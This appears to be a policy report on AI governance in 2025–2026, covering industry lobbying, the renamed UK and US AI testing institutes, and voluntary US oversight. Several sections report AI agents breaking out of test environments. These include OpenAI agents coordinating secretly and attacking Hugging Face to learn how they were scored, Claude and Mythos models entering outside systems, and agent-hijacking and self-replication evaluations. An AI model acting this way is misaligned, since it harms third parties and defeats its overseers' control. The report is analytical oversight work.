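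Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. This total excludes companies' spending on in-house lobbyists but includes some fees for other issues, because firms do not have to itemise fees by issue. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen advised Trump, more than tripled its spending on outside lobbyists to $1 million. The Recording Industry Association of America, which lobbied for stronger copyright protection against AI companies, spent slightly more.

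### Lobbying in Brussels

The digital industry was spending nearly €100 million a year on EU lobbying in 2021, far more than any other industry, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* (2021). Yet the EU was then preparing new laws on online platforms, and it later passed the AI Act. Spending rose to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, with Meta the largest spender at €10 million (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*). Campaigners compiled all these figures from the EU's lobbying register, which they describe as "riddled with inaccurate data" in Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025). Britain's register covers only consultant lobbyists and does not record their fees, so it cannot be used to produce a similar figure.

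A better test of influence is whether companies got what they asked for. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compared industry demands with the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal. The last column of this table adds what lawmakers adopted.

| Demand | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| DigitalEurope, a trade association: delay high-risk rules until at least a year after the technical standards are ready | Start depends on the standards, with a final deadline | Fixed delay, 16 months for most uses |
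| DigitalEurope: abolish the registration of AI systems | Abolish it for systems that their makers judge safe | Shorter registration for those systems |
| Google: allow sensitive data to be used to detect bias in all AI systems | Wider permission | Wider permission, with safeguards |
| Meta: pause the implementation and enforcement of the Act | No general pause | Duties on general-purpose models unchanged |

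The first three demands closely match the proposal, but that doesn't prove that lobbying led to the proposal. The standards were late, and European manufacturers and governments also wanted a delay. Companies got much less of what they wanted on the rules for general-purpose models, where the largest American developers had the most at stake.

### Why lobbying may have worked better

Companies probably gained influence because their arguments fitted what governments already wanted. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how thoroughly large AI companies adopted national security language when the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, wrote that open markets and "technological dynamism" best served American security. Officials would find a warning about China harder to dismiss than a complaint about costs.

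Companies' requests varied, however. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a study of the comments, found that the private sector generally wanted light regulation but was "far from monolithic". The Institute for Progress, a think tank, found that frontier developers focused on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement and avoided subjects such as evidence of risks. The White House plan went further on permits for data centres than commenters had suggested, according to IAPP.

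In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane and colleagues (2026) looked for industry influence in 100 news articles, 75 of them Reuters reports from around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. They found 249 instances of tactics that they considered a form of capture, in which regulation comes to serve an industry instead of the public. In the Reuters reports, the average number of instances per article rose from about two around the first two summits to about three around Paris. The most common justification for these tactics, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

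These counts depend heavily on judgement. Two researchers labelled each article separately, and at first they chose identical labels for only 21 articles and had no label in common for 35. They then discussed and settled their differences. The list of tactics is also very broad, and includes breaking existing privacy law and exaggerating what AI can do. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether any of these tactics changed a rule.

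Industry influence can also lead to more regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that rules written hastily tend to favour concentrated industries, which have more resources and a stronger interest in the outcome than the public does. Evidence that companies influenced a policy therefore doesn't show whether it became too lax or too strict.

### Slow growth and the investment boom

Slow growth explains much of why European governments were receptive to promises about AI, but not why they changed course in 2024. Europe had been falling behind since the 1990s, and the British economy was just as weak in 2023, when Rishi Sunak put safety first. Slow growth explains almost none of the change in the United States, which Draghi used as his example of success.

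New leaders partly explain the change. Labour won the British election in July 2024 and commissioned its AI plan that month. It was also cutting public computing projects, so it had good reason to prefer privately funded data centres. In Brussels, Ursula von der Leyen's second Commission took office in December 2024 and made competitiveness a priority well beyond AI, so its turn on AI was part of a wider change. Transparency International EU (2025) found that 421 of the Commission's climate-related lobby meetings mentioned simplification or competitiveness, while only 21 mentioned the Green Deal, the EU's main climate programme.

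British ministers postponed a promised law on frontier AI between November 2024 and June 2025. American influence is a more likely cause than slow growth, because the economy was weak throughout, while the US government became hostile to such laws during that period. However, ministers also wanted a broader bill that covered copyright.

The investment boom best explains the policies Biden and Trump shared. Both offered federal land for data centres, though Biden kept safety conditions. The boom therefore does more to explain why governments pursued opportunity than why they dropped safeguards. This explanation is also hard to test across countries. The United States was attracting huge investments and wanted to keep them, while the EU attracted far less and wanted more. If both situations lead to the same policy, the amount of investment does little to predict which policy a government will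 choose.

### Trade pressure from Washington

The Trump administration attacked European technology rules. In August 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told diplomats to undermine the EU's Digital Services Act. That summer Trump also threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules harmed American companies. "Show respect to America and our amazing tech companies or consider the consequences", he warned, as quoted by Kroet. Some members of the European Parliament thought the Commission's response was too weak. A spokesperson said that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, would fight back against unfounded claims.

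American pressure was probably not the main cause of the AI Act's delay. The timing is consistent with it, since the Commission ruled out a pause in July and proposed a delay in November. But the delay helped the many European companies with high-risk systems and left frontier developers' duties in place. If the Commission had mainly been responding to American pressure, it would more likely have relaxed the rules for OpenAI and Google first. The pressure may still have made European officials more willing to reopen their digital laws in general.

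### Did the alarm of 2023 fade?

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) analysed the public language of AI leaders and concluded that talk of rapid innovation and geopolitical competition had "eclipsed" the earlier debate on safety. It attributed the shift to technological, commercial and political forces. The analysis is good evidence that influential people changed how they talked, but it can't show what they privately believed.

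Most of the warnings in 2023 were about future systems, so a year or two without a disaster was weak evidence against them, although people naturally worry less when a predicted disaster does not arrive. Fading alarm cannot explain Trump's promise, which he made a month after the Bletchley summit, when official concern was near its peak.

This explanation fits Britain and France better, where leaders changed their emphasis more gradually. Events in 2026 also give it some support. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face that summer, the European Commission demanded information from developers, and British ministers announced new protective measures. Governments may respond more to events than to forecasts. But AI had also become much more capable by then, which would have worried officials even without an incident.

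### Were governments correcting an excess of caution?

Politicians who favoured the turn, including JD Vance and Draghi, usually said that earlier policy had been too cautious. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is quoted in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* calling the Republican promise a backlash against Biden's "overzealous" attempt to make AI policy alone by executive order. His complaint was partly about presidential power, so someone who wanted Congress to pass a strict safety law could share it.

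This explanation may well be right about what these politicians believed, but it is much less convincing about what the rules had done. Trump promised to cancel Biden's order in December 2023, the month before the Commerce Department sent companies its first mandatory survey. The reporting duty had not yet imposed any burdens, so he was objecting to ones he expected.

The comparison between countries also counts against the idea that governments changed course because their rules were too burdensome. The EU had the strictest rules for frontier developers and kept them, while the United States ended a light reporting duty and Britain postponed a law it had never introduced. The explanation fits the EU's high-risk rules best, because companies could show that they did not yet have the standards they needed to comply.

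### Which causes fit which government

In the United States, the election explains when policy changed. It is harder to tell how much of the new policy came from Republican convictions and how much from investors and lobbyists, because they mostly wanted the same things. The few cases where they disagreed are more informative. Trump's order against "woke" AI burdened companies, so party ideology evidently mattered on its own. His approval of chip sales to China helped Nvidia and went against his warnings about a race, which suggests commercial influence, though he also wanted good relations with Xi Jinping.

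Slow growth and a new government are enough to explain Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan. American influence probably also contributed to the delay of the frontier AI bill, but the public evidence for this is mostly timing.

In the EU, worry about competitiveness came before both Trump's return and the release of DeepSeek-R1, and it affected climate policy as well as AI. Lobbying probably influenced the details of the Digital Omnibus. Nobody can yet say how much of the delay was due to lobbying, American threats or late standards, since all three created pressure for delay in the second half of 2025. Internal Commission documents might settle the question. *Platform lobbying*, a study of how companies tried to influence the Digital Services Act, obtained such records through freedom of information requests.

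France wanted investment, and both France and India wanted a larger role for countries without leading AI developers. Such motives are common outside the richest countries. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found that every African national AI strategy it examined presented AI as a means of development, and that most treated risk as secondary. Nigeria, for example, links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy. Nigeria and Rwanda both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, so some governments probably agreed to its warnings without ever making catastrophic risk their priority.

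## Security in place of safety: what the renamed institutes kept

In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes. Officials used "security" for deliberate threats, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and "safety" for a wider set of harms that also includes accidents, biased decisions and loss of control. A government that switches to the narrower word may have dropped some of the work, or may be describing the same work in terms that its voters and allies find easier to accept.

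Loss of control is a good test of which happened, because it doesn't fit neatly under either "safety" or "security". Security specialists usually start by asking who the attacker is. If a model copies itself to an outside server without being told to, there is no attacker, and the cause is probably a flaw in its training, which makes it a safety problem. But the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommended, such as limited permissions and monitoring, are much like those a bank uses against a dishonest employee. An institute with "security" in its name can therefore justify studying loss of control, but its government can also leave the subject out without seeming inconsistent.

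### Britain's new name

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Two weeks before the announcement, Kyle (2025) was still writing to the chair of the Commons science committee about steps "to ensure AI safety".

Kyle said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would work more closely with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. Kyle also argued that the change would support economic growth, because people would adopt AI more readily if the government protected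 them from its misuse.

The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said its work would not change, which was not quite right, because its early evaluations had covered bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was deeply concerned about the loss of this work. A biased system can harm many people without any attacker. But Britain has other regulators for discrimination and data protection, and no other British body had AISI's experience of testing unreleased models for dangerous capabilities. If ministers had to cut something, bias was what other bodies could most easily take on.

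Kyle still treated loss of control as a risk. In a letter to Parliament about the renamed institute, he cited the International AI Safety Report and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. He added that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks but that the country must not ignore them.

The institute's output supports him. In April 2025, two months after the change, it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. The tests cover obtaining money and computing power, stealing the model's own weights, installing a copy elsewhere and keeping it going. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least half the time on 15 of the 20 kinds of task when given ten attempts at each. It could rent a server, for example, but models struggled to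 pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that no model yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

AISI also kept studying AI's influence on society. Its researchers led a study of political persuasion with almost 77,000 British participants. The study found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The government kept using the word "safety" too. AISI calls itself the world's largest government team for "AI safety and security research", and in March 2026 a junior minister promised to advance "the scientific field of AI safety", as Narayan (2026) records in *Artificial Intelligence*.

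### The agreement with Anthropic

On the day of the renaming, the government also announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic to explore how the company's models could improve public services and support scientific research. The memorandum was not a testing agreement and did not oblige Anthropic to give AISI access to its models.

The same department was now responsible for both testing Anthropic's models and finding uses for them. That is awkward, because a minister who wants a company's help with public services has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Personal ties have since grown too. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, became a senior adviser to Anthropic. In the *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, officials found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office in expectation of the job. Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities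 Action Plan, also took a senior role at Anthropic. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, asked how the government had assessed the conflict of interest before letting Clifford remain chair of its research agency, ARIA.

There is no public evidence that these ties softened AISI's findings. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially more capable at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). In October AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned attack through the software supply chain.

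AISI's lack of guaranteed access to models is a more serious weakness. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with industry. Anthropic was entitled to withhold the model because the arrangement was voluntary.

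### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The change was more abrupt in the United States. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, and the government sent none of the institute's staff to the Paris summit. That month news outlets reported that the institute's parent agency, NIST, might dismiss about 500 recently hired employees. The cuts would have hit the institute especially hard because it was barely a year old. NIST dismissed far fewer people, but the threat alone gave researchers a reason to look for other jobs.

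In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent outside researchers who worked with the institute a new agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety" or "AI fairness". NIST asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" instead. This was a different kind of bias from the one British ministers were removing from their own institute's remit.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. He said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards had always been voluntary.

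Lutnick told CAISI to agree on voluntary tests with American developers and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also gave it two tasks with no British equivalent: assessing foreign AI systems, including for hidden malicious behaviour, and helping to resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

| Subject | AISI after February 2025 | CAISI after June 2025 |
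|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Main focus | Main focus |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | New team with the Home Office | Not named |
| Bias | No longer a focus | "Ideological bias", through NIST's agreements with researchers |
| Loss of control | Research continued | Not named |
| Rival countries' models | Not a named priority | Test them for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other countries' AI rules | No role | Oppose those that burden American companies |

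Hidden malicious behaviour resembles what researchers fear from loss of control, but Lutnick treated it as something a rival might deliberately build into a foreign model. A flaw in training could produce the same behaviour in an American model, and his instructions gave CAISI no clear reason to look for it there.

The institute's main testing agreements survived. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let it examine new models before and after release. In 2025 CAISI used this access to test ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new vulnerabilities. The testers combined these with a trick to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions, and could then take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The agreements remained voluntary, even after Trump added a wider testing framework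 in June 2026.

CAISI's name changed again after the government adopted "Super Intelligence" as its term for AI. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### The international network

Ten members, including Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. They wanted to agree on how to test models, so that a developer would not face ten incompatible sets of tests. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator.

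The new name, which contains neither "safety" nor "security", describes the network's methods and leaves its purpose open. This suits a group whose members disagree about that purpose. The practical work continued, including joint tests in 2025 of AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity weaknesses. Governments with quite different policies can use a shared way of measuring models, but the network cannot require developers to take part.

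### Before and after in numbers

| Measure | Before the new name | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AISI budget | £100 million to start the original taskforce in 2023 | Roughly $80 million a year in 2026 |
| AISI technical staff | About 30 in spring 2024 | More than 100 by late 2025 |
| Models AISI had tested | 16 by January 2025 | More than 30 by December 2025 |
| AISI research grants | £8.5 million programme on protecting society, announced in May 2024 | More than £15 million, mostly for alignment |
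| CAISI budget | About $10 million in 2024 | About $10 million in 2026 |

The British figures show no sign that ministers were winding the institute down. AISI tested about as many models in the year after the change as in the 14 months before it, judging by the figure of 16 that Time magazine reported in January 2025 and the later figure in techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The grants are the clearest evidence that it kept working on loss of control. In July 2025 AISI and partners from several countries launched the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to find ways of making AI systems do what people intend. Alignment is a safety subject, so ministers were still funding safety research under the security name. The AI Security Institute puts its total grant funding at over £15 million.

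Publications are harder to compare, because a short blog post counts the same as a benchmark that took a year. But AISI did not become more secretive after the renaming. Ten months later it released its first public analysis of trends across all its tests, and in October 2026 it published several pieces on how agents behave and how to monitor them.

ABC News reported that CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of AISI's. The United States therefore spends far less than Britain on testing, although most of the leading developers are American. This gap already existed under Biden, so the new name did not cause it.

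### One evaluation from each institute

In January 2025, a few days before Trump took office, the US institute published a study of agent hijacking, the attack that CAISI later tried on DeepSeek's models. The testers gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordinary tasks in simulated offices, banks and travel agencies, and planted malicious instructions in the data it would read, such as emails. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. After specialists from the US and British institutes wrote new attacks for this model, the best one worked 81% of the time.

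They also found that, across a set of tasks, the attacker's average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. A developer that tests its model only once against known attacks will therefore underestimate the danger. This was security research, and the institute did it while it still had "safety" in its name.

AISI's July 2026 evaluation was also meant to be about security. To see how much help a model could give an attacker, the testers set several models a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published a week later, disclosed that in ten of the runs, or about 8%, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

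The agents did this without being told to, while looking for a way to solve the challenge, so a test of misuse also revealed a failure of control. The permissive conditions matter because an ordinary customer's agent would have had its filters on. The institute was also partly at fault for testing dangerous capabilities on a system with open internet access, and it has since tightened its security. Even so, the result was a marked change from December 2025, when *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's summary of AISI's first two years of testing, stated that no model tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

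### The letter of 29 November 2026

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. On 29 November AISI's directors sent Burnham a four-page warning letter, which the government published the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

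The fear is of a feedback loop in which a more capable AI does more of the research needed to build its successor, which can then do still more. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement if people no longer have any part in the process. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, explained that models already write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people still set priorities and judge the results. It also acknowledged that progress could slow. The institute's main worry was that faster development would leave less time to measure what a model can do and to build safeguards.

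De Zoete and Burnikell supported the warning with their own measurements. They had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every five months or less (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by nearly three and the second by more than five. The strongest models released since then were improving faster still. This gain is rapid, but it is in one field where answers are easy to check, so it doesn't by itself show that AI is about to take over AI research.

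Better evidence on that point came from METR, an independent evaluator that spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic had also redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. So AI is probably speeding up AI research, but outsiders cannot say by how much.

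The directors also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. This is hard to dispute, but the lack of evidence does not show that the techniques will fail.

According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, they also warned that clear proof of a sharp acceleration might come only once it was under way. This is the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues had described. A sceptic could object that the warning is impossible to refute, since a lack of proof would also be consistent with it. But companies could settle much of the question by telling governments how much of their research AI now does and how fast their unreleased models are improving. Sunak had also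 argued for acting under uncertainty in 2023, when he had almost no measurements to draw on, whereas by 2026 the government's own testers had three years of them.

### Burnham's guardrails and the Manchester Compact

Burnham used the letter the next day before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the House of Commons select committees. *Oral evidence* (Liaison Committee, 2026) records him saying that conversations in recent weeks had pointed to "a change in our posture" on AI. The longer transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that Anthropic and other companies had also told the government that intervention was necessary.

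In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and proposed four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
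- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants the G20 countries to adopt these ideas as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered other countries AISI's help. AISI was to publish proposals for international standards before the Miami summit in December.

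The third guardrail goes furthest. Burnham told the committee that the independent experts might work inside the companies, where they could see unreleased models and internal research. Liam Byrne, whose committee had recently listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, asked whether companies would accept this, given Anthropic's redactions. Burnham replied that even people in the industry were becoming worried. Their worry is encouraging, but it doesn't commit any company to accepting the experts. A week later, the business secretary rejected mandatory independent testing.

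Funding is also uncertain. The Prime Minister's Office said the Budget had provided another £500 million, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. But that sum also covers AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government did not say how much would go to testing models, though a large share could transform AISI's work.

The timing of the announcement shows how easily the two kinds of risk are confused. Three days earlier a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham told the committee that the attackers had used AI tools. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That is more than six times the average for those months, though some of the rise may be due to victims looking harder for signs of AI. The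 attacks are evidence of misuse and do not show that AI is escaping human control, but they probably made it easier for a prime minister to talk about that possibility.

Burnham's schedule is too slow given the urgency of the warning. The G20 leaders will not meet in Britain until November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will have grown more than fivefold by then. The compact also needs American support, but Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", ABC News reported.

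### Did the new names protect the institutes?

In the United States, the new name probably helped the agency survive. Trump had ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order, and many of his allies distrusted the word "safety". A small agency without a founding statute would have been easy to close. Seven weeks after Lutnick renamed it, the White House gave it a central role in America's AI Action Plan. But the change also narrowed its mandate, which left out loss of control. A year later, an American company's agents broke into Hugging Face with no human attacker behind them.

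Britain's institute did not need the same protection, because nobody had threatened to close it. In January 2025, a month before the renaming, ministers had promised to keep supporting it and to put it on a statutory footing. The new name may have made AISI more useful to the intelligence services and more acceptable to Washington. The institute lost its work on bias but kept its work on loss of control, so the renaming mostly changed how its work on catastrophic risk was described.

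The British and American institutes both had "security" as their main purpose in 2025, but only the British government kept paying for research on loss of control. The difference came more from ministers' instructions and funding than from the word itself. The narrow name could still matter later, because a future British minister who wanted to cut alignment research could argue that it was never a security subject.

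AISI's lack of legal power has limited it more than its name has, and by December 2026 Parliament had still not passed the law that would give the institute a statutory basis. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, worried about "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions" that have to respond, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In September 2026 Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had waited almost two months for AISI to confirm a meeting.

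## Voluntary oversight: the United States in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration began asking AI companies for early access to their most capable models, but still refused to make this mandatory. Less than eighteen months earlier, Donald Trump had ended companies' duty to report on such models. Officials initially changed their approach because new models had become good at breaking into computers. From July they also had to deal with AI agents that broke into outside systems without being told to.

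### Capable models and runaway agents

Most software contains flaws that nobody has noticed, and an attacker who finds one can exploit it until someone fixes it. Finding these flaws used to require experts, who were scarce. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) warned that models could now find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with very little human help. AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos in April had suggested much the same.

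A defender can use the same model to find and fix a flaw before an attacker finds it, so who gets the model first matters a great deal. This gave even officials who disliked regulation a reason to want early access. According to the accounting firm EY, the administration announced on 5 May that CAISI, its testing centre, had voluntary agreements with several leading developers to examine models before release.

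In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

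That is less sinister than an attempt to escape human control, but it is hardly reassuring. Pursuing a good score was enough to lead hundreds of agents to attack a real company, and they worked together even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

Other developers reported similar incidents. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

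Trump signed his order on frontier models on 2 June, the month before the Hugging Face attack, so he was responding to the danger from human attackers. He and the companies did not address agents that act on their own until September.

### The order of 2 June

Trump began his order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026) by praising his removal of "bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers, then acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

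Much of the order is about defending computers. Trump gave agencies 30 days to prioritise protecting military, intelligence and civilian systems. He told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which are real and decide which to fix first. He also wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get better defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

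For the models themselves, Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process:

- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified tests of hacking ability and choose a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models reach it and so count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on meets the definition.
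- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can start fixing flaws before the model is widely available.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could take part by offering much less. They come before the release to trusted partners, and the public release may be later still. The order gives officials no power to delay either release if the tests go badly.

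Trump ruled out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" under this part of the order. The clause does not mention reporting, so he could have restored something like Biden's reporting duty without contradicting it.

The new threshold is better than Biden's in one way, because it depends on what a model can do rather than how much computing power its training took. Critics of Biden's order had asked for this change. But the tests cover only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would escape review even if it could help someone design a pathogen or tended to deceive its operators.

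The process also comes too late for an accident like the one at Hugging Face, because an agent may escape during a company's internal tests months before the government first sees the model. Lawyers see a similar gap in the EU's AI Act.

The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This is useful against criminals, but federal hacking law generally requires intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent breaks in without being instructed to.

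### The version Trump would not sign

The administration had debated the order for months, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Trump was due to sign an earlier version in front of technology executives on 21 May, but cancelled the event because he did not like the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed the June version without a ceremony.

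Politico published the draft the day after the cancelled event. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials had wanted 14. In PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the consultant Craig McDonogh attributes the delay to pressure from the industry, including from David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post. McDonogh's account is second-hand, but it fits the change Trump made. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also describes the final text as more favourable to companies.

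Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the two texts nearly identical. The only other notable difference BGR found was a new requirement that agencies consult the commerce secretary. It is odd that this was added late, since CAISI, which had led the government's testing since 2025, is part of the Commerce Department.

Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. But according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*, both the draft and the final order ruled out licensing. So the last argument was about 60 days of voluntary access.

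Those 60 days matter if the race with China is close. CAISI estimates that the United States leads by eight months. A 90-day wait would use up more than a third of that lead, and a 30-day wait about an eighth. But these figures overstate how much of the lead would be lost, because a developer can keep working on its next model while officials test the current one. The developer could also have refused to wait.

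### The unpublished framework

In July, officials were working out the framework's details with companies, including benchmarks, timelines and who could have access to advanced models, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. On 3 August, an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026).

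The White House briefed companies the next day. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. More than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House had still not published the framework.

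Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them, but that does not justify hiding the procedure. The public could safely know how long a review takes, what officials may do with a model and how they choose trusted partners. The choice of partners is especially sensitive because early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable and officials could use it to reward friends.

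Secrecy also puts small developers at a disadvantage. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs had complained about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. JD Vance's complaint that safety rules protect established companies applies more to his own administration's framework than to Biden's reporting duty.

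A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked Trump to publish the framework in September. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), praised the aim of safe innovation but objected to a confidential process for reviewing models.

It is hard to tell how much companies have used the framework. The order allows for nondisclosure terms, so outsiders could not know whether officials had examined a model released in the autumn of 2026 unless the company or the government told them.

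### The White House Accord

After the summer's break-ins, Trump turned to the companies' leaders. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six companies: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. They declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The accord has four layers of controls and audits:

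1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
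4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

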